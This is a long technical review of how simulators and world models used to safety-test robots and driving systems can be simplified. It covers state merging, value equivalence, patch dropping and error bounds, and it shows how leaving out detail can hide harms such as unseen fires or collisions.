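Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, uses a definition that combines the two. For merging states, it requires that

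$$\sum_{s' \in C} \kappa(s', o \mid s, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} \kappa(s', o \mid r, a)$$

for every action $a$, observation $o$ and group $C$. A grouping that satisfies this is called a bisimulation. Replacing each group with a single state gives a smaller transducer with exactly the same interface.

The second condition has to hold for each observation separately. Suppose that a red light in state $s$ means the system has moved to group 1 and a green light means group 2, while in state $r$ the colours mean the opposite. If both lights are equally likely, the two states produce the same mix of lights and the same mix of next groups, but merging them would lose the link between the light and what happens next. (The definition of bisimulation printed in *AI in a vat* sums over observations in the second condition, which would let this case through. Its proofs use the stricter version.)

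Rosas and colleagues illustrate the possible reduction in states with a robot that handles a deck of 13 cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and its camera registers only whether the top card is red or black. A simulator that tracks every card needs a state for each of the 13! possible orders, or about 6.2 billion. Suppose seven of the cards are red and six are black. Two orders with the same pattern of colours show the same colour now and will still match after any move, so the simulator can treat them as one state. That means 1,716 states are enough, one for each pattern.

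### The fire that disappears

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A robot stands at a door, which is open or closed, and there may or may not be a fire in a distant room, so there are four possible states. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, or push the door, which has a 90% chance of moving it to the other position. Each push also has a 1% chance of starting the fire, because it tugs on a frayed cable. Once started, the fire keeps burning. The robot can see the door but not the fire.

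| State | Door open after a push | Door open after waiting | Fire burning after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no fire | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Closed, fire | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Open, no fire | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| Open, fire | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows match in everything the robot can observe, and so do the last two. Each pair meets both conditions, so the tester can merge the four states into two, "closed" and "open". The small world reproduces the robot's interface exactly, so no robot, however clever, could detect that anything is missing.

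But the two-state world has no fire, so a test run in it misses every fire the robot would start in the four-state world, even though the robot can't tell the two worlds apart. In the four-state world, a robot that pushes the door 100 times starts a fire with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

The remedy is to record the harm as well as the observation. At each step, the simulator now outputs both what the robot sees and whether the fire is burning, but passes only the first to the robot. The two "closed" states no longer meet the first condition because they produce different pairs of outputs, and the same is true of the two "open" states. No states can merge, so the simulator needs all four again. The mathematics is unchanged because the tester can choose any outputs for a transducer. **The people assessing the system therefore need an exact match for its observations and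 the harms together, not just for its observations.**

Exact reduction keeps anything that could ever affect what the system observes, and it drops harms whose effects the system never observes. If smoke from the fire eventually reached the robot's camera, even a thousand steps later, the burning and non-burning states would lead to different observations and could not merge. But an AI agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person may see only the word "sent", and a delivery robot may never return to the street where it blocked an ambulance. Assessors care a great deal about such harms, so they must name them before anyone reduces the model.

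The number of states the model needs depends on what the assessor wants to know. Suppose the push can start any of ten independent fires, none of which the robot can see. A model that records each fire separately needs $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ states. If the assessor only wants to know whether any fire has started, four states are again enough, because once one fire has started, further fires don't change the answer.

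### Splitting the world into modules

Testers can also avoid the large number of states by dividing the model into parts. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is possible. Its main example is a solar-powered Mars rover, whose world consists of three connected transducers. A navigation module turns motor commands into camera images, a weather module produces sunlight, and a power module calculates the battery voltage from the motor's consumption and the sunlight. With, say, 1,000 positions, 10 kinds of weather and 100 battery levels, a single model needs a million states, while the three modules need 1,110 in total and can run in parallel.

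The reverse, splitting one large model into modules, is harder. Boyd and colleagues define "intransducibility" as how much the past helps predict a candidate module's future beyond what its current state and inputs already provide. If it is zero, the candidate can run as a separate module. Their algorithm finds the smallest module that passes this test, splits it off and repeats the search on the remainder. When several candidates tie for smallest, the choice between them can change the final division.

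The door example splits into two modules. The door module takes in pushes and produces what the robot sees, while the fire module takes in the same pushes and produces the harm. Since the fire never affects the door, the tester can run the robot with the door module alone, record the pushes and calculate the chance of a fire afterwards. This way, the tester can model ten separate fires with ten two-state modules instead of 2,048 joint states.

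However, Boyd and colleagues cover only networks in which influence runs one way. Two cars that react to each other at a junction would therefore have to stay in one module. Many of the hardest situations for a driving system involve this kind of interaction, which limits how much the method can save there.

### How small can an exact model get?

Merging states with identical predictions always gives a correct smaller model. It may not give the smallest one, because a state can also be redundant when its predictions are a mixture of other states' predictions.

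We can find such redundancy by giving each state a row of numbers that lists the probability of every possible sequence of observations, for every sequence of actions, if the world starts in that state. The canonical dimension is the number of linearly independent rows, meaning the number left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the others remaining. If it equals the number of states, no transducer can generate the same interface with fewer states. In the card model, moving cards from top to bottom eventually reveals the whole pattern of colours, so no pattern's row is a weighted sum of the others, and 1,716 states is the minimum.

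If the canonical dimension is lower than the number of states, a smaller transducer may or may not exist, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest one. There may also be several models that can't be merged any further. Cifuentes constructs a simple interface whose transducers have no common simplification, even when merging is allowed to introduce errors. Two teams could therefore start from different but equally correct simulators, merge every state they can, and end up with two small worlds that don't correspond state by state.

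Another invented example shows why a low canonical dimension may not help. A robot faces two drawers, each of which is full or empty. It can restock them, after which a display shows the new, random contents of both. Or it can open one drawer and look inside, but this empties both. The four states are "both full", "left only", "right only" and "neither". The chance of finding something is:

| State | Left drawer full | Right drawer full |
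|---|---|---|
| Left only | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both full | 1 | 1 |

The last row equals the first plus the second minus the third, and the same relation holds for longer sequences, so the canonical dimension is three. But no ordinary simulator can use only three states. To leave out "both full", it would have to represent that state as a random choice among the remaining states with probabilities of 1, 1 and −1, which is impossible because a probability cannot be negative.

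In a generalised transducer, the weights still add up to one, but some may be negative, so Rosas and colleagues call them quasi-probabilities. Allowing negative weights makes it possible to reduce any transducer with a finite number of states to its canonical dimension. A standard method is to collect the predictions in a matrix, use singular value decomposition to find its independent directions, and keep only those.

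The drawback is that the states no longer mean anything, because nobody can sample a state with a probability of −1. A tester can still run the robot, because the weights always give each possible observation a probability between 0 and 1. But an engineer who asks what was in the drawers when the robot failed gets only a list of positive and negative weights. Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. It is often a bad trade-off for safety work, because assessors usually want to know why a failure happened as well as how often.

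The saving can also be smaller than it looks, because the number of states, the measure of size used in the theory, is mainly a measure of memory. Three states with weights may take more arithmetic at each step than four ordinary states, since the simulator has to update every weight instead of following one state.

### The smallest model that uses only the past

We can get a unique smallest model without negative probabilities by allowing only predictive models, whose state contains nothing beyond what past actions and observations reveal. The simulator of the drawers is predictive because the display always shows what is inside. A simulator that fixes the order of a shuffled deck in advance is not predictive, because its state includes the next card before the robot could know it.

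The smallest predictive model is the epsilon-transducer. It treats two histories, $h$ and $h'$, as equivalent when they lead to the same predictions for every possible future:

$$h \sim h' \iff \Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h) = \Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h').$$

Each group of equivalent histories becomes one state. The current state, the next action and the next observation together determine the next state, because the action and observation extend the history. Rosas and colleagues prove that any predictive model of an interface can be reduced to this one by merging states. Its states therefore contain everything a system could usefully learn about its surroundings through that interface. An assessor could compare those states with what a system has learned.

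"Smallest predictive" doesn't mean smallest overall. For the deck of cards, the epsilon-transducer must remember the colours the robot has seen since the last shuffle, and in what order. With seven red and six black cards, this comes to 3,431 states, about twice as many as the 1,716 colour patterns. (Rosas and colleagues put the figure at roughly 13², on the grounds that only the numbers of red and black cards matter. That is too low, because a robot that goes through the deck a second time meets the colours in the same order.)

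The difference in the number of states can be infinite. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with a single hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, the other holds it, and after each action a noisy sensor reports its value. An ordinary simulator needs two states, but the epsilon-transducer needs infinitely many because the system can keep holding the bit and collecting evidence. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, two readings that agree make the system 98.8% sure of the bit, three make it 99.9% sure, and each further matching reading changes the prediction slightly, which requires another state.

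Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to one controller, which holds the bit once or twice after each reset and then resets it again. Long runs of holding never occur, so five states are enough to model everything that happens. If the model receives an action this controller would never take, it enters a sixth state and outputs a failure from that point on.

Reducing the model from infinitely many states to six means giving up the guarantee that it works for every system under test. If a software update made the controller hold the bit a third time, the six-state model could not predict the result, but it would enter its failure state, which would alert the tester. A neural network simulator trained on one controller's recorded runs has the same gap without the warning, and may produce a plausible but wrong observation. Anyone who tests successive versions of a system in a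 simulator built around the first version should check whether the new version takes actions that the simulator doesn't cover.

### Tracing a harm back to its cause

Once assessors have found a harmful state, they may want to know how the system got there. Rosas and colleagues study transducers that can also run in reverse. Starting from the harmful state, such a model draws, at each step, an earlier state and observation that could have led to the current one. Repeating this many times shows which situations tend to come before the harm and where a different action might have prevented it.

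Not every transducer can do this. It works if the state after a step and the action taken in that step are enough to work out the probabilities of the state before it:

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, \text{all actions}) = \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that led from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The deck of cards can fail this test if it starts in a known order. Its order just before a shuffle then depends on how many cards the robot had already moved, which can't be recovered from the shuffle or the shuffled deck. The model becomes reversible if the robot can move the bottom card to the top instead of shuffling, because the action and the resulting state then determine the previous state.

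The four-state door model fails too, because when the fire is burning after a push, the chance that it was already burning before that push depends on how many pushes came earlier. The tester can still work backwards, but needs the full record of actions. After 100 pushes and a fire, Bayes' rule gives the first push a 1.6% chance of having started it and the hundredth a 0.6% chance. The first is more likely because the hundredth could start the fire only if none of the others had. The two-state model has no burning state to start from, so the question of whether the fire was already burning can't arise.

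### What exact reduction requires

All of these reductions require a complete model. Before checking which states can merge, the tester must know the probability of every observation and next state for every state and action. These probabilities are easy to specify for a card game, but specifying them for a busy junction is most of the problem that critics raised against Dalrymple's proposal, and exact reduction doesn't solve it. Learned video simulators don't supply a table of these probabilities either, because their internal state is a huge set of numbers with no list of separate states to compare. Merging also preserves the model's errors, so if the original gives the wrong stopping distance on a wet road, the reduced version will too.

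Exact merging also requires a perfect match. Suppose heat from the distant fire makes the door stick slightly, so that a push moves it 89.9% of the time instead of 90%. The burning and non-burning states now differ in what the robot observes, so they can't be merged under the exact theory, even though practical tests might never detect the difference. Real environments are full of such faint influences, so exact merging may save little in practice. Cifuentes and others allow small errors at each step, but these can build up over a long run.

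The interface specifies the order of steps but not how long each one takes, so two simulators can have identical interfaces even if one takes a second to produce each observation and the other takes an hour. If the delay matters, as it does for driving software with a slow planning routine, the tester has to include time in the observations or the state.

The most serious practical limit is that the interface includes everything the system observes, which for a driving system with cameras means every pixel. Exact reduction can remove a hidden fire or the order of unseen cards, but it has to reproduce the texture of the road and the pattern on a pedestrian's coat, because a neural network might respond to them. Video simulators need so much computation because they generate those pixels. To avoid that computation, testers must change what the system receives, for example by replacing the images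 with a list of objects and positions. The system could then detect the difference, so the guarantee that it will behave the same way no longer applies.

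## How do simulators leave out detail that a task does not need?

Engineers who give up on an exact match can leave out whatever seems irrelevant to the task, but they need a rule for deciding what is relevant. The rule might depend on rewards, on which parts of an image influence the next action, on which objects move, or on where a camera will point.

Researchers developed most of these methods to help robots plan or learn. The robot uses the world model to predict the result of each possible action, whereas a tester would use it as the robot's environment. An omission that does little harm in planning can do much more harm in a test.

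### Keeping what affects the reward

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that designers assign to outcomes, such as +1 for each metre driven and −1,000 for a collision. The value of a state is the total reward a policy is expected to collect from that state onward, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor, $\gamma$.

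Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity shouldn't try to predict every change in the world. It only has to get the consequences for value right. They compare models using the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right].$$

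Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ picks in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $v$ is any function that gives each state a number. The comparison covers only the policies and functions that matter for the purpose at hand, written $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$. Two models are value equivalent for that choice if

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi} v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi} v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

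The two models can predict quite different next states, as long as the averages agree.

This freedom makes smaller models possible, but it can also remove a failure. Suppose a car brakes late. In 99% of cases it stops well short of a pedestrian, an outcome with a value of 0, and in 1% it hits the pedestrian, an outcome with a value of −1,000. The average is −10. A simpler model predicts that the car always stops uncomfortably close, in a state with a value of −10. The two models are value equivalent for this policy and this $v$, so a planner would assign late braking the same value in both, but a tester would never see a collision in the simpler one.

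The tester can rule out the simpler model by adding a function to $\mathcal{V}$ that gives each state the probability that a run from there ends in a collision. Its average is 1% in the first model and 0% in the second, so the two are no longer equivalent. But in longer runs, nobody can write this function down in advance, because it is the failure rate the tester is trying to find. A more practical option is to add a separate output for the harm, which worked for the hidden fire.

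Grimm and colleagues prove that the more policies or functions a model has to be right about, the fewer equivalent models there are, until only the true one remains. But a few functions constrain a model very little. A world with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. By their formula, requiring a model to be right about ten functions under every policy can still leave up to 36,000 of those probabilities free.

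"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" compares policies trained inside models of a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. Policies trained in value-equivalent models generally earned more reward than policies trained in models that learned to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. The experiments measured only reward. The paper also argues that MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a form of value equivalence.

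Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, apply a similar rule to camera images. A network called an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and training makes the distance between two lists match the distance between the situations:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W(\mathcal{P}_i, \mathcal{P}_j).$$

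The second term measures how far apart the likely next states are, again using $d$. Two images of the same traffic under different clouds lead to the same rewards now and later, so the encoder gives them nearly the same list. This method is a softened version of exact merging that compares rewards instead of observations.

The encoder leaves out anything that doesn't affect the reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues note that an encoder trained for a walking robot would leave out objects that the robot might later need to pick up. It would also leave out a bystander, unless the reward depended on what happened to the bystander.

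They tested the method on a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles. Their car drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for a controller trained directly on pixels and 107 for DeepMDP, another method that learns a compact representation. Its crash intensity was also higher than DeepMDP's, at 2,673 compared with 1,958. If that figure is a total for each drive, their car had a slightly lower crash intensity per metre, so which car looks safer depends on the measure. The reward put little weight on crashes. The direct penalty for a collision impulse of 2,673 newton-seconds offset the reward for only 27 centimetres of progress, although a crash can also prevent further progress.

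Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual version of the distance measure cannot represent certain distinctive situations, because it defines the gap between rewards imprecisely.

### Dropping parts of the image

Image patches are an obvious target, because the cost of attention grows with the square of their number. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning*, use the simplest possible rule and drop patches at random. Their robot plans as follows:

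1. An encoder turns the latest camera image into a grid of patches.
2. The program keeps a random half, say, and discards the rest.
3. For each of many candidate action sequences, the world model predicts how the remaining patches will change.
4. The planner compares these predictions with the same patches in an image of the goal, improves the best candidates and chooses one.
5. The robot acts, and the next planning step starts with a new image and a new random selection.

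The model never calculates what happens in the discarded patches. Chun and colleagues prepare it for these gaps during training by dividing the patches into two random groups and allowing attention only within each group.

Dropping half the patches lowered the average success rate over six simulated tasks from 69.8% to 69.7%. On one task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, it cut planning time per step from 173 to 82 seconds, and successes fell from 45 to 42 out of 60. Dropping 70% of the patches reduced the success rate on that task to 28%. A real robot arm putting a block in a cup succeeded in 80% of trials whether it planned with half the patches or all of them.

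Choosing patches by estimated importance did no better than choosing them at random. Chun and colleagues attribute this to the selection methods judging importance from the starting and goal images, and so discarding areas that look empty in both. If an object then moves through a discarded area, the model predicts the same outcome for every action, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. In a navigation task where the planner could judge progress only by vision, random selection succeeded in 58.3% of runs, attention-based selection in 21.7%, and planning without vision in 16.7%.

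The same blind spot would be worse in a safety test, since a pedestrian who steps into an empty part of the road is the kind of object it hides. Randomly dropping objects would also be riskier in a test than in planning. A planner that misses an object can recover at the next step, because a real camera delivers a new image. A system under test sees only simulated images, so it can't react to anything the simulator has left out.

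Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse-WAM*, base the selection on the robot's actions instead. They speed up world action models, which are robot controllers that generate a short video of the expected future together with the actions to take. For one such controller, Cosmos 3 Nano Policy, the future consists of eight compressed frames with 360 patches each, and generating it takes four denoising steps. The method works like this:

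1. The first denoising step processes every patch and stores the results.
2. The program measures how much attention each planned action pays to each patch in the corresponding future frame.
3. In each frame, it keeps the 80 patches with the highest scores, which tend to lie where the gripper meets an object.
4. It adds 104 "anchors", in the same positions in every frame, where attention is steady over time. These provide context such as the rest of the gripper.
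5. The other three denoising steps process only these 184 patches, along with the camera input and the actions. The skipped patches continue with the corrections stored in the first step.

Xie and colleagues ran the controller ten times on each of 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 36.8% of runs with all patches, 35.5% with the selected ones and 31.7% with an equally large random selection. With 1,200 runs per setting, chance could easily explain the gap between all patches and the selected ones, but probably not the drop to 31.7%. Informed selection beat random selection here, unlike in Chun's tests. One plausible reason is that the program makes a new selection for each batch of actions, using the predicted future as well as the current image.

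The method ran 1.81 times as fast as the ordinary controller. Part of that gain came from general software improvements, and the method was 1.59 times as fast as a full version with the same improvements. On a real robot, the speed-up was 2.08 and the average success rate was 75.0%, compared with 77.8% for the full version. The success rate rose slightly for packing objects, stayed the same for stacking cups, and fell from 83% to 67% for inserting a battery. If there were twelve trials per task, which would fit the percentages, the battery task had two fewer successes.

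An average can hide a loss that falls mostly on one kind of situation. In a robustness test with another controller, removing 68% of the patches cut average success from 70.9% to 63.0%. Success barely changed when the language instructions were altered, but it fell from 51% to 31% when the camera was moved.

Caching, which reuses old results for the whole image, may reduce quality less than dropping patches does. *RoboWorM* (2026) compares ways to speed up robot video models and finds that caching made them 1.7 times as fast on average with almost no loss of quality, while dropping patches gained less speed and lost the most quality. But *CtrlCache* (2026) shows two caching methods removing an arched doorway from a scene whose overall layout still looked right, which would change the test for a robot that had to go through the doorway.

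### Updating only what moves

When a robot pushes one box on a crowded table, the other boxes usually stay where they are. Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, built a model that takes advantage of this. It works with a list of positions and angles instead of images. For each box $i$, a small network called the gate decides whether the box will move ($g_i = 1$) or not ($g_i = 0$). A second network predicts the displacement $\Delta_i$, and the new position is

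$$\hat{p}_i^{\,t+1} = p_i^{\,t} + g_i \Delta_i.$$

If the gate is 0, the model copies the old position exactly. This model was compared with a "dense" model, which predicts every position afresh and so makes small errors even for boxes nobody has touched.

After 20 steps with eight boxes, the dense model's error was 1.170 and the sparse model's was 0.182. But predicting that nothing moves gave an error of only 0.108, and it also beat the sparse model with three and five boxes. Most boxes stay still, so a model can get a low average error by predicting no movement. A driving simulator in which no other car moved could score well on the same measure, but it would miss every crash caused by another driver.

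For the boxes that did move, the sparse model's error after one step was 0.466, hardly better than the 0.470 from predicting no movement. Its gate detected only 71% to 81% of those boxes, depending on how strongly training discouraged it from reporting changes. Each missed movement could hide a collision. The sparse model has about a tenth as many parameters as the dense one, but Thakkar and colleagues found that it ran no faster. A planner using the sparse model pushed a box to its target in 23% of attempts, compared with 15% for random actions and 100% for a planner using the true simulator.

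Another way to save work is to simulate only the surroundings that the system directly interacts with. *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022) describes a simulator that does this, using a trained predictor to supply the effects of everything farther away. For example, a traffic simulator could model one junction car by car and use the predictor to estimate when cars arrive from the rest of the city. In *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020), a planner for traffic control made better decisions with this less accurate simulator than with the full one, especially when it had little time, because it could try more options. Safety testers gain less from the extra runs because more runs don't correct a simulator's errors.

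### Refining only the views a robot will have

A scene built from only a few photographs has large gaps. Instead of improving the whole scene, Fang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-EGO*, improve only the views that a robot's camera will have while it performs a given task. Their robot is a humanoid that walks up to a chair and sits down. They start with a handful of photographs, six in their main image tests, and repeat the following steps three times:

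1. They run an existing controller in the simulated room until they have 12 successful runs, and record every position of the head camera.
2. For each position, they calculate how much of the picture the scene can't yet show and how much of it a rough 3D model of the room can guide. Multiplying the two gives a score.
3. They pick 12 high-scoring positions, spread out in time.
4. A video generator creates each missing view from the nearest photograph and the 3D model.
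5. They add the new pictures to the reconstruction at half the weight of the real photographs.

The work happens before testing, so it makes the scene more accurate but does not make each frame faster to produce. On 48 held-out robot views, the scene scored 19.06 decibels on a standard measure of picture accuracy and the best rival scored 14.23, which means the scene had roughly a third of the rival's squared pixel error. Accuracy fell to 16.18 decibels when Fang and colleagues generated the same number of views along random camera paths, so concentrating on the robot's own views helped.

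The researchers then trained five policies in R2S-EGO scenes and five in scenes made with GaussGym, a rival method. The GaussGym policies sat down successfully in 87.2% of runs in their own simulator but in only 4 of 40 trials on the real robot. The R2S-EGO policies succeeded in 97.6% of runs in their simulator and 33 of 40 real trials. The GaussGym result shows how far a policy's score in the simulator it was trained in can exceed its success on a real robot. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, explains that such a score can't certify a policy because training has already adapted the policy to the errors that the test is supposed to reveal.

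The way R2S-EGO chooses views is a problem for safety testing because its first step discards failed runs. A robot that stumbles or misses the chair may look at parts of the room that don't appear in any successful run, and the method does not prioritise those parts. Fang and colleagues also didn't check how accurate the scene's collision surfaces are, although a tester would need accurate ones to tell a near miss from a collision.

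### Writing a program for each scene

*VDAWorld* (O'Mahony, Cipolla and Tewari, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to write a new simulator for each scene. The simulator leaves out fine textures and static backgrounds. The model receives one picture and a caption, and uses image-analysis tools to find the objects and their shapes. It then selects a way to represent them, such as solid blocks or particles of water, and a suitable physics engine. It writes a Python program with a starting state, a sequence of actions and rules for what happens next, then runs the program, checks the frames and corrects the code.

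In VDAWorld, a vision-language model writes a program to simulate each scene, and the program's running time depends on how complicated the physics is. A video model takes just as long to generate a still pond as a flood. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, ran about 100 times faster than complex scenes involving heat. On PhysicsIQ, a benchmark of filmed physics experiments, VDAWorld took 11 minutes per scene, including the time to write the program, while the video model Wan2.2 took 30. The advantage could grow in safety testing, because testers can run the same program thousands of times once it is written.

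On PhysicsIQ, VDAWorld scored 37.3 out of 100 and Wan2.2 scored 36.8 with one attempt each. With the best of three attempts, the scores were 49.7 and 46.2, but a tester who doesn't know the right answer can't pick the best attempt. VDAWorld did better than Wan2.2 on solid objects in both settings and worse on fluids and heat. O'Mahony and colleagues warn that misrecognising objects can produce a simulation that is consistent but doesn't match the scene.

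For a safety assessor, the program's main advantage is that it is readable. An engineer can see whether it includes friction, for example, and add a line that records every collision. However, it doesn't produce realistic camera images, so, like driving simulators that skip sensor rendering, it can't show whether a vision system would have recognised an obstacle.

### What the experiments measured

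| Work | Main measurements | Real-world test |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm and colleagues | Reward | None |
| Zhang, McAllister and colleagues | Reward, distance driven, crash intensity | None |
| Chun and colleagues | Task success, planning time | Two robot-arm tasks |
| Xie and colleagues | Task success, speed, amount of computation | Three robot-arm tasks |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Position error, detection of movement, planning success | None |
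| Fang and colleagues | Picture accuracy, success at sitting down | 80 trials with a humanoid |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Accuracy of motion, reasoning scores, running time | Comparison with filmed experiments |

None of these experiments tests whether a reduced simulation leads to the same safety conclusion as a detailed one. The simulated highway experiment measures harm by crash intensity, but it compares driving policies within one simulator. The humanoid trials counted a robot's loss of balance as a failure, but they also counted any other need for an operator's help.

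Task success is a poor measure of safety because a robot that drops a block and a robot that hits someone both score zero. If removing patches raised dangerous collisions from one to five per 1,000 runs, and all of these runs would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate would fall by 0.4 percentage points. That is far too little to detect in the 1,200 runs that Xie and colleagues made per setting.

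*Compression Forcing* (2026) comes closer to what a tester needs. It describes a world model that stores its history in compressed form, and compares the success rates and ranking of several robot policies in that model with those in the real environment. But it uses only 50 simulated runs per policy. Even a policy that passed all 50 could have a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence, before allowing for errors in the model.

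Engineers who debug driving software use the failure to decide what is relevant. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes methods that take a simulated crash and remove the road users that aren't needed to reproduce it. The smaller scenario runs faster and makes it easier to see which interaction caused the crash. These methods need a crash that the fuller simulation has already found, and the road users they remove might have caused a different crash.

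## When does leaving out detail change the safety verdict?

A reduced simulation is wrong somewhere by design. Whether that changes the safety verdict depends on how its errors build up, which details the designers kept, whose behaviour they used to choose them, where the system under test goes, and whether a whole physical effect is missing. (Harms that the system can never observe, such as the hidden fire, are a problem even when everything else is right.)

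### Small errors add up

Exact merging requires states that behave identically. Testers who accept states that behave almost identically need a measure of "almost", and the usual one is total variation distance. If $P$ and $Q$ are two ways of assigning probabilities to the same outcomes, it is the largest gap between them on any event $A$:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

If a coin lands heads 50% of the time and a simulated coin lands heads 51% of the time, the distance between them is 0.01.

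Now suppose that at every step, whatever the state and the action, the reduced simulation's probabilities for what happens next are within a distance $e$ of the detailed ones. Imagine running both simulations side by side with the same system under test. We can link their random draws so that, as long as they have matched so far, they match at the next step with a probability of at least $1 - e$. The chance that they still match after $H$ steps is then at least $(1-e)^H$, and only runs that have stopped matching can end differently. So for any event, including a crash,

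$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le 1 - (1-e)^H \le He.$$

In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound for approximately merged states and show that no smaller bound holds in general.

With $e = 0.0001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten steps per second, the guarantee is 0.1 (or 0.095 with the exact formula). If the reduced simulation has a failure rate of one in a million, the detailed one could have any rate from zero to nearly 10%. To reduce the guarantee to one in a million, the tester would need an error per step of one in a billion, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the failure rate.

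Bian and Abate also calculate how well an observer could tell two such simulations apart. If a coin toss decides which one the observer watches, the best possible guess after one run is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} d_{\text{TV}}$, which is at most 54.8% here. Two simulations can therefore be very hard to tell apart after one run, even though one crashes in 9.5% of runs and the other never does.

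The bound describes a worst case, in which every error makes a crash more likely. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives an example in which one world stays in a good state for ever, while the other has a small chance of leaving it at each step. In a safety test, this would be a one in 10,000 chance of a crash at each step that the simulator leaves out. But if an error of the same size affects only the colour of a passing van, and the car ignores colours, the failure rate doesn't change. The bound depends only on the size of the errors, so it is the same in both cases. A simulation with a useless guarantee may still be good, but step-by-step accuracy alone can't show that it is good enough for rare failures.

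The same reasoning is well known in reinforcement learning as the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that if a model's probabilities and rewards are close enough to the true ones, any policy has nearly the same value in both. In their version, the permitted error shrinks with the square of the number of states times the number of steps. The form that researchers now use, which Lobel and Parr restate, no longer depends on the number of states. If the rewards are accurate and lie between 0 and 1, the values $V$ and $\hat{V}$ in the two models satisfy

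$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.999 corresponds to looking about 1,000 steps ahead, and the highest possible value is 1,000. An error of $e = 0.0001$ allows a difference in value of 99.9, again about 10% of the maximum. The allowed difference grows with the square of the run length because one wrong step can affect the reward at every later step, whereas a crash counts only once per run.

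Lobel and Parr replace this formula with a tight one, which gives 90.8 in the same example. The improvement is larger when the errors are larger. With $e = 0.01$, the older formula allows a difference of 9,990, ten times the highest possible value, and the tight formula allows 909. Because the new formula is tight, better analysis can't lower these figures further. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train the simulator.

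*Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008) gives similar bounds for merging states that behave nearly alike, even when the matching actions have different names. In a cross-shaped maze, for example, going south from the tip of the northern arm is equivalent to going north from the tip of the southern arm. The method reduces the maze's 25 squares to six or seven groups. With the numbers used above ($e = 0.0001$, $\gamma = 0.999$), one of the paper's bounds allows an error of about 200 out of 1,000.

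The theorems also cover only policies that treat all the states merged into a group alike. A neural network that acts differently in two merged states, for example because of the pattern on a coat, is not such a policy, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### A detail can matter for harm and hardly affect reward

Designers who keep the details that affect reward can still remove most of the failures from a simulation, even if the reward includes a penalty for collisions. Suppose a hospital robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1,000 for hitting somebody. In half of all runs, the lift is slow and the robot loses 4 points. In one run out of 1,000, somebody is kneeling behind a trolley, and the robot hits them in 5% of those runs. All other causes produce one collision per 100,000 runs, so the true collision rate is six per 100,000.

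| Detail left out | Error in average reward | Collisions missed per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow lift | 2 points | 0 |
| Kneeling person | 0.055 points | 5 |

Leaving out the person changes the average reward by only 0.055 points per run, because the simulator misses five collisions per 100,000 runs and each collision loses the robot 1,100 points, including those for the failed delivery. Leaving out the lift changes the average reward 36 times as much. A method that ranks details by their effect on average reward will therefore keep the lift if the simulator can include only one of the two, and the simulator will then show a sixth of the true collision rate.

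The designers could raise the penalty. At about 40,000 points per collision, the two details would matter equally. But a learned model also has to learn from its data that kneeling people get hit. 10,000 recorded runs would include about ten kneeling people, and there is a 60% chance that the robot hit none of them. In that case, the model could not learn that kneeling people matter, however large the penalty.

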